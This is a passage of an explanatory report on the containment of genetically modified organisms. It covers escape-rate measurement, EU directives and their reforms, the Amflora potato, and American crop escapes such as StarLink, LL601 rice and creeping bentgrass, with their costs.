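To measure how often such barriers fail, biologists grow the strain with everything it needs and count the living cells. They then spread a known number of cells on plates that lack the nutrient, or that trigger the kill switch, and wait several days. Each colony that appears grew from a surviving cell. The escape rate is the number of colonies divided by the number of cells spread, so ten colonies from a billion cells give a rate of one in 100 million. The NIH's guidelines require a rate below that for the stricter of their two grades of disabled host.

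If no colonies grow from *N* cells, the escape rate, meaning the share of cells that survive despite the containment, could still be as high as about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. In 2015 geneticists at Yale altered *E. coli* so that three of its essential proteins depended on an artificial amino acid. None of about 100 billion cells survived without it, which puts the escape rate below roughly three in 100 billion.

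Even these low rates can leave many survivors, because cultures contain so many cells. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, or a trillion in a one-litre flask. At an escape rate of one in 100 million, 10,000 of those cells could survive without the nutrient. In a 10,000-litre fermenter, 100 million could.

Mutations can also weaken the barrier. A mutation that breaks a kill switch helps the cell, especially if the switch slows its growth, so its descendants may take over the culture (further training can likewise remove an AI model's safeguards). An escape rate measured in a fresh culture may therefore be too low for an old one. In soil and guts, unlike on laboratory plates, other microbes may supply the missing nutrient or pass on a working copy of the missing gene. Even after a kill switch has worked, other bacteria may take up DNA from the dead cell. Designers can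 combine several mechanisms, but the escape rates multiply only if the mechanisms fail independently.

For these reasons, biological containment usually supplements physical barriers. Under the directive, a disabled recipient or vector is considered in the risk assessment and is not a listed laboratory measure. It can bring the work down to a lower class and so reduce the physical barriers the laboratory needs. The reliability of the disabling is therefore important, and national authorities have disagreed about it.

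### Activities by class and disputes over classification

The most detailed figures come from the European Commission's *Details from individual Member States on their experience with Directive 2009/41* (2016), which lists notifications by country from June 2009 to June 2014. The national figures add up to 4,400 notifications in class 1, 5,482 in class 2, 497 in class 3 and 29 in class 4. Classes 3 and 4, which always need consent, made up about 5% of the total. Germany and France together accounted for two-thirds of all notifications, and France for 20 of the 29 in class 4.

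These totals are rough. The Netherlands did not divide its 519 new notifications by class, and the French numbers are round enough to look like estimates. The total certainly understates class 1 activity, because most users do not have to notify each new project and Britain counted only premises.

From 2019 to 2021, only Germany, France, Sweden and Hungary authorised class 4 work, while twelve others authorised work only up to class 3. The pandemic led to more higher-risk work, and research on the virus that causes COVID-19 made up about 30% of class 3 activities in Germany. From 2022 to 2024, notifications were stable or rose slightly in several countries, and most were still for class 1 or 2 work. Class 3 notifications rose in Spain, France and Hungary but fell sharply in Italy.

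Some shifts between classes may reflect changes in how work is classified more than changes in the work itself. The Netherlands suggested that its class 2 notifications had fallen partly because some viral vector systems were now in class 1. France, by contrast, recorded a 39% fall in class 1 and a similar rise in class 2.

Many of the disputes concern weakened microbes. Finland and Ireland had trouble classifying attenuated pathogens, which have been made less able to cause disease. Sweden struggled to choose between class 1 and class 2 for work with viral vectors that cannot replicate. Ireland asked authorities in other countries how they classified attenuated lentiviral vectors, which derive from the family of viruses that includes HIV, and settled on class 2. Britain wanted the Commission to publish a list of vectors with several disabling changes that would qualify for class 1, because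 it thought users often chose too high a class.

The choice between class 1 and class 2 matters to both laboratories and the authorities because each new class 2 activity requires a notification. About 90% of Britain's notifications were for class 2, and its officials thought they spent a disproportionate amount of time on the less risky ones. They proposed that a laboratory should notify only its first class 2 activity, with an internal safety committee approving the rest. The European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2016) records similar complaints from Ireland and Denmark that class 1 users face considerable paperwork for organisms considered harmless.

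The Netherlands objected that the rules for modified microbes were stricter than those for natural pathogens. In the tuberculosis example, the directive's consent procedure applies because the laboratory added a harmless gene, even though the natural bacterium causes the same disease. Other laws, such as those on worker protection, still cover the natural bacterium, but the difference in rules is hard to justify by risk alone when the modification adds no risk.

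### Inspections and accidents

Because users classify their own work, inspections are the main check on class 1 and an important one on the other classes. The directive requires inspections but sets no frequency. Between 2019 and 2021, a few countries inspected no premises, mostly because they had no notified work, while the rest inspected between 6% and 100% of theirs. In the previous period, inspectors usually visited class 4 laboratories every year and class 3 laboratories every one to five years. Some countries checked class 1 and 2 premises only remotely or did not routinely inspect them.

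Inspectors mostly find missing records, gaps in training and poorly maintained equipment, but they have also found more serious failures. Between 2014 and 2018, some laboratories had not notified their work or had put it in the wrong class, which may have left them with too few barriers. Between 2022 and 2024, inspectors again found people using facilities without approval for the required containment level. National authorities judged the problems in this later period to be minor, and users usually corrected them in time.

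An authority cannot inspect a laboratory it does not know about. Cyprus had approved only one research institute but suspected that others might have duties under the directive, so it wrote to every organisation it thought might be working with modified microbes. Belgium has raised the problem of amateur biologists who run experiments at home and may not know or follow the rules.

The accident reports describe some alarming events but little lasting harm. Britain reported eight accidents for 2009 to 2014, including a dropped box of 36 plates of the plague bacterium and a centrifuge failure that could have released modified *Legionella* into the air. Slovakia reported three fires. Belgium had a fire in a biological waste room, and nobody informed the authority. According to the Commission, laboratories changed their procedures after such accidents and gave affected staff preventive treatment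 or vaccines.

The next report, for 2014 to 2018, describes two infections. A laboratory worker was infected in Germany, and in Britain someone was infected by a needle while preparing a modified vaccinia virus in a class 2 laboratory. Investigators of the British case found that the risk assessment, the training in handling needles and the emergency procedures were inadequate. Germany also reported that a faulty fermenter had discharged a large amount of class 1 cell culture.

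Member states reported no accidents for 2019 to 2021 or for 2022 to 2024. The European Commission takes the latest figure to suggest a high level of containment. That may be right, but part of the drop could come from which countries report and what they count as an accident. Britain had left the European Union by the time of these reports. The Commission had also already noticed that countries differed in how they distinguished an "accident" from a lesser "incident". The Netherlands, for instance, described an injury from a needle carrying modified influenza as an incident, while Britain listed needle injuries as accidents.

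Several countries still reported incidents in the years without accidents, including power cuts, small leaks and misclassified waste. Some authorities have issued criteria for deciding when a release is significant, based on the organism, the amount and the containment level. Most rely on biosafety officers to judge each case. The figures are therefore better evidence that nobody noticed serious harm from an escape than that nothing escaped.

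## How releases are assessed, staged and authorised

A laboratory may begin class 1 work once it has notified the authorities of its premises, but nobody in the European Union may currently release a GMO without written consent, however harmless it appears. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the applicant to first assess what the organism could do outdoors. Part B covers consent for experiments such as field trials, and Part C covers consent for products. An EU regulation adopted in June 2026 will exempt many gene-edited plants from this procedure, and a pending proposal would shorten it for modified microbes.

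### The environmental risk assessment

The applicant carries out the assessment, and the competent authority checks whether it is adequate. Annex II of the directive divides the work into six steps. Take maize that resists insects. It carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars when they eat the plant. The assessment would go roughly like this:

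1. Identify traits that could cause harm. The applicant compares the maize with the same maize without the gene, grown under the same conditions. One possible harm is that the protein kills butterfly caterpillars on nearby plants dusted with maize pollen.
2. Judge how bad each harm would be if it happened. Losing some caterpillars of a common butterfly matters less than losing the last colony of a rare one.
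3. Judge how likely each harm is. This depends on how much pollen lands on the plants that the caterpillars eat, and on whether the maize flowers while they are feeding.
4. Combine severity and likelihood to estimate the risk from each trait.
5. Choose measures to manage the risk, such as border rows of ordinary maize to catch the pollen.
6. Judge the overall risk with those measures in place.

Step 2 assumes that the harm will happen, so an applicant can't skip over a severe harm just because it is improbable. The NIH committee made this kind of mistake when it approved the ice-minus trial.

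The risk estimate is usually a word such as "low" or "negligible", with reasons, and the directive does not require a number. In 2018 the Commission renamed the steps but kept their order.

The applicant's assessment has to cover direct, indirect, delayed and cumulative long-term effects. A caterpillar's death from eating pollen is a direct effect. If insects evolve resistance to the protein and farmers go back to spraying, that is an indirect effect, because it comes about through a chain of events. It is probably also a delayed effect, meaning one that may appear only after the release has ended. Cumulative long-term effects, which a single field trial can hardly measure, are the combined effects of many consents on, for example, soil fertility, food chains and antibiotic resistance.

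The assessment depends heavily on the comparison with the unmodified crop, including how farmers use it. The modified maize may be better for butterflies than the crop it replaces if farmers would otherwise spray insecticide, but it may be worse if they would not.

The risk also depends on where the organism is released, so the applicant has to describe the receiving environment: the site, its surroundings and the species that live there. Maize has no wild relatives to cross with in most of Europe, but in Mexico it can cross with teosinte. Sugar beet can cross with the sea beet that grows along many European coasts. A gene for drought tolerance might give a wild plant little advantage in Ireland but a large one in southern Spain.

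A good result in one country does not prove that a release would be safe in another. The applicant may use data from similar organisms in similar surroundings, but the authority still has to judge each case. A product dossier must account for the different places where people will use the product, which for a crop could range from Finland to Sicily.

The directive has a special rule for antibiotic resistance genes. Only a small share of cells take up new DNA, so biologists often add a resistance gene as a marker, then use the antibiotic to kill the cells that lack it. The marker usually stays in the finished plant, and bacteria in the soil or in an animal's gut might conceivably acquire it. The directive called for phasing out markers that "may have adverse effects" by the end of 2004 in products and by the end of 2008 in experiments. This wording left room to argue about which markers were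 harmful, and the argument later delayed the Amflora potato for years.

### Loosening containment by steps

The step-by-step principle of the 1990 directive still applies under its successor and covers both the scale of a release and its containment. A crop might move from the laboratory to a glasshouse, then to a small plot where staff remove the flowers, then to trials at several sites, and then to the market. Some AI developers similarly open their models to successively wider groups.

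The principle appears in the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves. It matters in practice mainly because a product dossier must contain the results of earlier releases, including any the company carried out outside the EU. Another recital rules out marketing a GMO meant for release until it has been satisfactorily field-tested in the ecosystems its use could affect. But the directive sets no plot sizes, number of seasons or pass marks, so the authority must decide whether one step has produced enough evidence to allow the next.

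A small trial limits the harm an organism can do, but also what people can learn from it. A quarter of a hectare planted for one summer is too small and too brief a trial to show a pest population evolving resistance, for example. In Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, which reported their first results in 2003, scientists tried to fill this gap by splitting dozens of ordinary farm fields between herbicide-tolerant and conventional varieties. The modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds than the conventional crops, and so less food for some insects and birds, while the modified maize had more. These differences came from the herbicides and the timing of spraying, not directly from the added gene, and a tiny plot would probably not have revealed them. Annex II covers such effects because it lists changes in farming practice among the ways a GMO can cause harm.

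### Consent for an experiment

An experimental consent is limited to a particular organism, site and period. The developer applies to the authority of the country where the release will take place and gives the dates, the size of the site, the quantity of organisms and the method of release. The application also describes how the developer will monitor the trial, destroy the organisms and treat the site when it ends, and respond to an emergency. One application can cover several sites if the organism and purpose are the same.

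If the authority misses its 90-day deadline, the developer still has to wait. Other member states receive a summary and have 30 days to comment, but the host country decides. Leaving the decision to the host country is reasonable for most small plots, but less so for an organism that could easily cross a border.

If the organism behaves unexpectedly, or new evidence of risk appears, the developer must immediately take protective measures and inform the authority. The authority can then change the conditions, suspend the trial or end it. After the trial, the developer reports any risks it found, with particular attention to products it plans to submit later. Public registers record the location of each trial. Nobody may sell the harvest without a product consent.

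If authorities know enough from experience with certain organisms in certain ecosystems, the Commission can approve a "differentiated" procedure for them. The developer then submits a smaller dossier but still needs written consent.

### Consent for a product

A product consent is valid throughout the EU, so every member state can raise objections before it is granted. The company applies in the country where it first plans to sell the product, and that country's authority has 90 days to write an assessment report. If the authority concludes that the product should not be sold, it rejects the application, although the company may apply again in another country. If the authority is in favour, the Commission sends the report to the other member states within 30 days. They and the Commission then have 60 days to raise reasoned objections and a further 45 days to settle them. If no objection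 remains, the first authority grants the consent.

If an objection remains, the decision moves to the EU level. The Commission consults scientific advisers, now the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and puts a draft decision to a committee of national representatives. They vote by qualified majority, which gives more weight to larger countries. Under the original rules, a draft without enough support went to ministers in the Council, who had three months to act. If they also failed to reach a majority, the Commission could adopt the decision itself. Since 2011 an appeal committee of national representatives has taken the Council's place.

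The deadlines in the directive's 2001 text add up to about seven months if nobody objects and about 18 months if somebody does. But time spent waiting for more information from the company does not count, and the directive does not limit how often officials can ask for it.

The first consent lasts no more than ten years. The company must apply for renewal and submit its monitoring results at least nine months before the consent expires, and it can keep selling the product until the authorities decide. A consent may restrict the product to certain regions or set conditions to protect particular ecosystems. It applies only to the uses the company named, so permission to import a crop for processing does not allow farmers to grow it.

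### Monitoring, traceability and suspension

The company monitors its own product under a plan attached to the consent. Case-specific monitoring checks a risk that the assessment identified. For insect-resistant maize, the company might collect pests from fields and test whether the maize's insecticidal protein still kills them. General surveillance looks for effects that nobody predicted, for example through questionnaires to farmers. General surveillance is harder than case-specific monitoring because nobody knows in advance what to measure, and a slow decline in an insect population can have many causes.

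The labelling duty for transfers between laboratories also applies to products on the market. Each authorised organism has a unique code, and a separate 2003 regulation requires businesses to pass this code to the next buyer and keep records for five years. Member states also register where farmers grow modified crops.

These records help authorities find a product's buyers, but not pollen or seed that has left the field. The directive does not explain how to retrieve an organism once it has spread. One recital says only that "means should be sought" to make control or retrieval easier if there is a severe risk.

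Member states may not normally block an authorised product that meets the conditions of its consent. Under the safeguard clause, however, a government can provisionally restrict or ban the product's use or sale if new evidence, or a new scientific assessment of existing evidence, gives it detailed grounds for considering the product a risk. It must immediately give its reasons to the Commission and the other member states. The EU must decide within 60 days, not counting time for scientific advice or for the Council to act.

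Political opposition to modified crops does not meet this test. In 2015 the EU amended the directive to let member states also forbid cultivation for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy. Before that, a government that objected on such grounds had a strong incentive to present its objection as scientific.

### The separate route for food and feed

Regulation 1829/2003 created a more centralised procedure for food and animal feed. The company still applies through a national authority, but EFSA assesses the application for the whole EU from the start, so other countries no longer wait for one country's verdict before raising objections. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, not counting time spent waiting for more data. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision. National representatives vote on the draft, so governments can still deadlock even when there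 is a single scientific opinion.

One application can cover food, feed and cultivation. If the company wants farmers to grow the crop in Europe, a national authority carries out the environmental assessment for EFSA, using the principles of Annex II. Authorisations again last ten years and are renewable.

The regulation also applies to foods that contain no living organism, such as oil pressed from modified soybeans. These foods need a GMO label unless the only GMO material is accidental or technically unavoidable traces of authorised GMOs, making up no more than 0.9% of any ingredient.

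### The Amflora potato

Amflora was a potato for the starch industry. Ordinary potato starch is a mixture of amylose and amylopectin, and manufacturers of paper and adhesives mainly want the amylopectin. Plant scientists suppressed a gene the potato needs to make amylose, so its starch was almost all amylopectin. The potato also contained a marker gene, *nptII*, that gives resistance to the antibiotics kanamycin and neomycin.

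The Swedish company Amylogene, later part of the German chemical group BASF, applied in Sweden in 1996 under the old release directive. A new directive replaced the old one in October 2002, while the application was still pending, so the company had to add to its dossier by January 2003. By then several governments had been blocking new approvals for years while they waited for stricter rules on labelling and traceability. Sweden sent the Commission a favourable report in 2004, but other countries objected, and the case moved to EU level. In 2005 BASF made a second application under the food and feed regulation, because the pulp left after starch extraction can be fed to cattle.

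EFSA had given favourable opinions by early 2006. National representatives failed to reach a qualified majority for or against cultivation in December 2006, and ministers also failed in July 2007. The Commission could then have decided alone, but the antibiotic-resistance marker was now in dispute. EFSA had treated kanamycin and neomycin as having little medical importance, and in 2007 the European Medicines Agency disagreed. In May 2008 the Commission asked EFSA for another opinion, and in July BASF sued the Commission for failing to act. EFSA concluded in June 2009 that the marker was unlikely to cause harm, although two of its experts dissented.

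On 2 March 2010 the Commission authorised BASF's genetically modified potato, Amflora, in two decisions, one for cultivation and industrial use and one for feed. Growers had to keep it apart from other potatoes and deliver it to designated starch factories. Farmers in Sweden, Germany and the Czech Republic planted it that year, while Austria, Luxembourg and Hungary banned it. BASF stopped trying to sell modified crops in Europe in January 2012.

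Hungary had also challenged the authorisation in court. On 13 December 2013, in *Hungary v Commission*, the EU's General Court annulled both decisions on procedural grounds, without finding that the potato was dangerous. The Commission had relied on EFSA's 2009 opinion but had not put its amended drafts to the committees of national representatives before adopting them. It argued that the substance of the drafts had not changed. The judges replied that the scientific reasoning had changed, and that the committees might have voted differently if they had seen it.

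The directive's deadlines account for only about 18 months of the nearly 14 years between application and consent. Much of the rest came from a change of law partway through, a political deadlock and the dispute over the marker gene. Of these, only the marker dispute concerned a scientific question specific to this potato, and a version without the gene would have avoided it. Another round of committee votes would have avoided the court's reason for annulment, and would probably have taken only months.

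### Gene-edited plants

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants altered by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from the same species or from one that can cross with it. Plants with genes from species that cannot cross with them stay under the ordinary GMO rules.

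According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants need the same consents as other GMOs. The Commission still has to write detailed rules on the evidence developers must submit, and it collected public comments on them until 28 September.

The lighter category 1 is for plants that conventional breeding could have produced, which the regulation defines with numerical limits. For targeted mutagenesis, breeders may insert or substitute up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at a time and delete any number. They may make up to three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and up to 20 in total for each copy of the plant's basic chromosome set. Plants intended to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. Any plant covered by the regulation that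 does not qualify for category 1 falls into category 2.

| | Ordinary GMO plant | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment under GMO law | Full | Data requirements adapted to the plant | None |
| Permission | Separate consents for trials and products | Same | One check of the plant's status, valid for trials and products |
| Duration | Up to ten years, renewable | Normally unlimited after the first renewal | No expiry date |
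| Monitoring plan | Required | Required unless the developer can justify leaving it out | None |
| GMO label | On products | On products | None, but seed and planting material must carry an "NGT-1" label |
| National cultivation bans | Possible | Possible | Not under GMO law |

The category 1 check covers the plant's DNA and intended traits, not its risks. Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies for category 1. Other member states and the Commission can object within 20 days. If they do, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA. If the developer goes straight to the market, EFSA and the Commission each have 30 working days. Offspring from ordinary crosses keep the status without another check. Approved plants are listed in a public database. Organic farmers are not allowed to use them.

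Category 1 plants are therefore exempt from the environmental assessment and its step-by-step evidence. They remain subject to the laws on ordinary seeds and food, including their emergency powers.

Supporters of the regulation argue that the old procedure is disproportionate for changes that breeders could have made by other means. It is also hard to enforce, because a laboratory cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision". They expect it to lead to a new generation of crop varieties.

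Opponents object to the loss of labels and safety checks. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. ANSES, the French food safety agency, criticised the scientific basis of the Commission's original equivalence criteria in 2023. EFSA replied in 2024 that changes of the same types and numbers occur in conventional plants, and that the potential risks are similar.

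EFSA's reply is good evidence that such changes are not new in kind. It doesn't show that every category 1 plant will be harmless, but there is no such guarantee for conventional varieties either, and Europe requires no environmental assessment of those. The critics' argument about combinations is stronger. A conventional breeder might never find 20 chosen mutations in one plant, while an editor could make them together, and the limits on the number and size of changes do not separate trivial combinations from those that make a plant more invasive.

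The rule on herbicide tolerance is also inconsistent. A herbicide-tolerant plant needs a GMO consent if it was made by gene editing, but not if it was made by older chemical mutagenesis. Yet according to the regulation's recitals, careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique.

### Modified micro-organisms

The second reform is still a proposal. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directives 2001/18/EC and 2010/53/EU* (2025), part of the Biotech Act package, would change the market rules for modified microbes in products other than food and feed, such as fertilisers, pest control and treatments for polluted soil. It would apply whatever technique the developer used. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GMOs, points out that this includes microbes with genes from other species.

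All these microbes would still need a risk assessment and consent. A Commission representative assured members of the European Parliament of this in March, according to Agence Europe's *Genetically modified micro-organisms will continue to be subject to risk assessment*. But the Commission could adapt the data requirements to microbes, and consents would not expire. Developers would face adapted requirements for detection methods if they could show that no test can detect, identify and measure their organism.

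A further category of "low-risk" microbes would get a faster procedure with fewer data. Under the original proposal, a microbe would have to meet three conditions:

- Scientists have characterised its identity and DNA well.
- It belongs to a group that EFSA presumes safe after an assessment found no safety concerns.
- It contains no genes of concern, such as acquired antibiotic resistance, that are not naturally present in the parent organism.

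The developer could also propose having no monitoring plan if field results and the risk assessment supported this. The Commission would set much of the detail later.

The Commission argues that the directive was designed with plants in mind, and that microbial products may become obsolete before they complete the procedure. EuropaBio's *Building beyond the Biotech Act to unlock microbial innovation* (2026), a statement from the biotechnology industry association, adds that the EU has approved no modified microbial product outside healthcare. An overly burdensome procedure could explain this, but the lack of approvals alone does not show how many companies tried or why they failed. The proposal also draws on a 2024 EFSA opinion, which found that hazards depend on the changes in a microbe rather than the method used to make them, and that some microbes can be assessed with less data.

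ECVC (2026), a European farmers' group, opposes the weaker risk assessment, the detection exemption and the unlimited consents. Testbiotech warns in *European Commission plans to accelerate the release of genetically engineered microorganisms* (2026) that many of the planned uses, such as bacteria in the guts of farm animals or in pesticides sprayed outdoors, carry significant risks. Citing political urgency, the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment and instead promised a staff document with the evidence and a cost-benefit analysis.

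The case for unlimited consents seems weaker than the case for adapting the data. The Commission reasons that a ten-year limit adds little to safety because most products will be off the market by then. But a soil bacterium's descendants can go on living in the soil after the company stops selling it. Companies would still have to report new risks, and governments could still use the safeguard clause, but both depend on somebody noticing a problem, whereas a renewal date forces a review even if nobody has. Dropping the monitoring plan for some low-risk microbes as well would make it less likely that anyone notices a problem.

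Member states agreed their negotiating position in June 2026, Inf'OGM reported. According to Save Our Seeds, the Parliament has since voted for a narrower low-risk category, so the two still have to negotiate the final text. Member states would have two years after the proposal enters into force to change their national laws, so the present procedure could remain in place for modified microbes until 2029 even if the negotiators agree quickly.

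## What the two sets of rules achieved and cost

Release rules have failed to stop some unapproved modified crops from getting out, and they have also kept useful ones off the market. There is less evidence about contained work. EU countries reported no accidents for 2019 to 2024, but inspectors have found traces of modified production strains in some enzymes and vitamins.

Most of the well-documented crop escapes happened in the United States, where farmers grow far more modified crops than in Europe. They are therefore better evidence about American supervision, which was fairly loose, than about the European directives. A 2005 audit found that USDA did not track where field trials were or review companies' plans for containing them, according to High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*.

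### Maize and rice in the food supply

StarLink was a maize from Aventis CropScience that made its own insecticide. The EPA allowed it in animal feed but not in human food, because the insecticidal protein might cause allergies. To meet that condition, thousands of farmers and grain stores had to keep StarLink separate from other maize that looked the same.

They failed within three years. In September 2000 a laboratory chosen by campaigners at Friends of the Earth found StarLink in Taco Bell taco shells. Kraft began a recall before the government could run its own test, according to the journalist Worth Wren. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the mixing to pollen drifting into neighbouring fields and to shared harvesting, transport and storage.

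*StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy*, by IATP, an advocacy group critical of Aventis, reports that farmers planted StarLink on no more than 0.5% of American maize land in 2000. That year's StarLink crop came to only about 80 million bushels. But Aventis estimated that more than 430 million bushels from the 1999 and 2000 harvests contained some StarLink, according to *Starlink stats* (2001), a copy of a news report on the campaign site GMWatch.

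Removing StarLink took years but seems to have worked. Food companies recalled more than 300 products. USDA bought StarLink grain at a premium, and Aventis agreed to cover the cost. The government also planned to spend $15–20 million buying contaminated seed, according to BioCentury's *USDA to purchase StarLink-contaminated seed*. The EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone. USDA's tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the StarLink protein. Removal was easier because most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year and maize rarely survives without farmers to grow it.

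LibertyLink 601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, had no approval beyond its field trials. According to farmdoc, a University of Illinois service on farm economics, Aventis began the trials in December 1998, first in Puerto Rico and then in four southern states, and never asked for permission to sell the rice. In January 2006 the rice company Riceland discovered traces of modified DNA. Bayer, which had since bought Aventis CropScience, notified USDA in July.

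USDA sampled 57 rice varieties from the 2002 to 2006 harvests. It found 601 in only one, Cheniere, and a sister line, 604, in one other, according to ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007). Cheniere and 601 had both grown at a research station linked to Louisiana State University between 1999 and 2001, but after a year's work investigators could not establish whether pollen or mixed-up seed had caused the contamination. USDA took no action against anyone. The modified rice had probably been in commercial seed for several years before anyone looked for it.

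Japan banned American long-grain rice, and European ports turned shipments away. Rice futures fell by nearly 14%, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers $750 million, according to farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. USDA stopped the distribution and planting of the variety that contained 604, but it lifted the restrictions on 601 in November 2006 because that plant closely resembled a rice it had already approved. Changing the plant's status solved the legal problem at home, but it did not help exporters whose customers had not approved the rice.

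### Grass and oilseed rape in the wild

Creeping bentgrass is much harder to remove after release than maize. It is a perennial used on golf courses, with flea-sized seeds and pollen that the wind carries to wild relatives. Scotts and Monsanto engineered a version that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. In 2003, while USDA was still deciding whether to approve it for sale, farmers planted 80 acres in Idaho and 420 in Oregon to produce seed.

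Two windstorms that August scattered seed from the Oregon fields well beyond the control area, and pollen fertilised ordinary bentgrass as far as 13 miles away. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told High Country News that she had warned officials that allowing seed fields amounted to approving the plant. Earlier, smaller trials could hardly have shown how far the genes would spread. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* points out that most studies of gene flow take place in greenhouses or on plots too small to capture this. This is a weakness in the step-by-step principle, because any trial large enough to reveal this kind of spread can also cause it.

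USDA fined Scotts $500,000, the legal maximum. Then in 2010 landowners in Malheur County, Oregon, across the Snake River from the Idaho fields, found the bentgrass throughout their irrigation system after noticing that Roundup no longer killed it. Control reportedly cost $250,000 a year, and crews fell behind every summer because Roundup was the only herbicide they could legally use near water. The grass has also crossed with two other species, and the hybrids do not look like bentgrass, so they are easy to miss. Ellis (2018) reported that Scotts had recorded a large decline in the number of plants in the county, but High Country News found nobody who expected to eradicate them.

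In 2015 Scotts promised not to sell the grass, and USDA agreed that after three more years the company could stop paying for its control. USDA lifted its restrictions on the plant in January 2017. USDA's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016) gives as reasons that the grass was unlikely to be a plant pest, which was the only ground for refusal, and that it was no weedier than ordinary bentgrass.

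That comparison holds only where nobody sprays glyphosate. *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* reports an experiment in which ordinary plants mimicked glyphosate-resistant ones. These plants grew more shoots and flowers in sprayed plots, most likely because the spray had weakened their competitors. The US Forest Service had objected to the resistant grass because Roundup, which contains glyphosate, was one of its best tools for controlling bentgrass in natural areas.

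Oilseed rape spreads when seed falls off lorries and trains. In 2010 ecologists surveying roadsides in North Dakota found that most of the wild-growing rape they tested was modified, and two plants tolerated two herbicides, a combination that no company had sold. That broke no rule, because American farmers may grow modified rape. But botanists have also found glyphosate-tolerant rape beside railway lines in Switzerland, where nobody may grow it. The seed probably arrived as an impurity in imported grain. Workers can pull the plants up, but they have to keep checking because the next shipment may bring more seed. These stray plants have cost little so far. A mix-up in commercial seed cost more. In 2019 French inspectors found traces of unauthorised modified rape in seed that Bayer had sold, and the company had farmers in France and Germany dig up thousands of hectares.

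### Harm to health and nature, and loss of money

GAO counted six unauthorised releases into the American food and feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. Third parties detected four of them, a developer one, and USDA's inspectors one. The inspectors found maize that the company ProdiGene had engineered to make a protein for pig vaccine. Plants left over from an earlier trial had come up among soybeans, and USDA ordered 500,000 bushels of soybeans destroyed before anyone could sell them.

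Smaller lapses were more common. From January 2003 to August 2007, USDA recorded 712 actual or possible violations by crop developers, 98 of which may have involved a release into the environment. The developers reported most of the violations themselves. USDA's inspectors checked records and fields but had no budget for routine genetic tests of the surrounding land. They found that at least 96% of inspected trials complied, but without those tests this is weak evidence that modified genes did not spread.

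No one has shown that any of the six releases harmed people, animals or the environment. StarLink was studied most closely. The CDC, the American public health agency, identified 28 people who had apparently had allergic reactions after eating maize products, and a government laboratory developed a test for antibodies to the StarLink protein in their blood. The CDC found no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions, but it could not completely rule this out, partly because a food allergy can occur without detectable antibodies. It also noted that the question was hard to investigate after people had eaten the maize.

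Of these cases, the bentgrass comes closest to ecological damage, because it clogs ditches and has passed its engineered gene to other species. It is partly a matter of definition whether this is harm to an ecosystem or a nuisance to farmers, but clearing the ditches is a real burden on the people who have to do it.

The financial losses were far larger and better documented. One group of economists estimated that StarLink cost American maize producers between $26 million and $288 million in a year, out of sales of about $15 billion, and cost the government between $172 million and $776 million more in farm support. An estimate for Greenpeace put the worldwide cost of the two rice incidents at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. These ranges are wide because many other factors affect grain prices.

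Nearly all of this loss came from the plants' legal status and buyers' reactions to it. In another of GAO's six cases, American farmers sowed about 72,000 acres in 2006 and 2007 with maize seed that contained low levels of an unapproved Dow variety, Event 32, with no detectable effect on trade. USDA had told trading partners how closely the variety resembled another Dow maize, which Japan and other countries already accepted. The rice also had a close relative with American approval, but Europe and Japan still restricted imports.

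### What Europe approved and what it cost

The EU authorised no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Five governments, including France's and Italy's, declared in June 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003.

A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It also found that national bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval for them. Critics of European policy describe the ruling in different ways. *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, 2025) says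 that the WTO found no evidence for the EU's claims of risk. *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* (Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, 2025) gives undue delay as the ground, which is closer to what the panel decided about the moratorium.

Field trials declined as well. Developers notified regulators of roughly 250 a year at the peak in the late 1990s, and by 2001 the number had fallen by about three-quarters. It partly recovered later in the decade and then fell again. According to Lubieniechi and colleagues, EU research on modified crops shrank by 90% between 2010 and 2016, and only five member states were running open-field trials as of 2017.

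Since 2000 the EU has approved one modified crop for cultivation, the Amflora potato, and BASF soon withdrew it. The only modified crop that EU farmers still plant is MON810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mainly in Spain and Portugal. In the United States, USDA had cleared 118 modified plants by the time GAO reviewed its work in 2016. Lubieniechi and colleagues report 147 for Canada, though the Canadian category includes some plants that are not genetically engineered. The EU is less reluctant to import modified crops than to grow them. It has authorised dozens for import, and its farm animals eat a great deal of modified soya.

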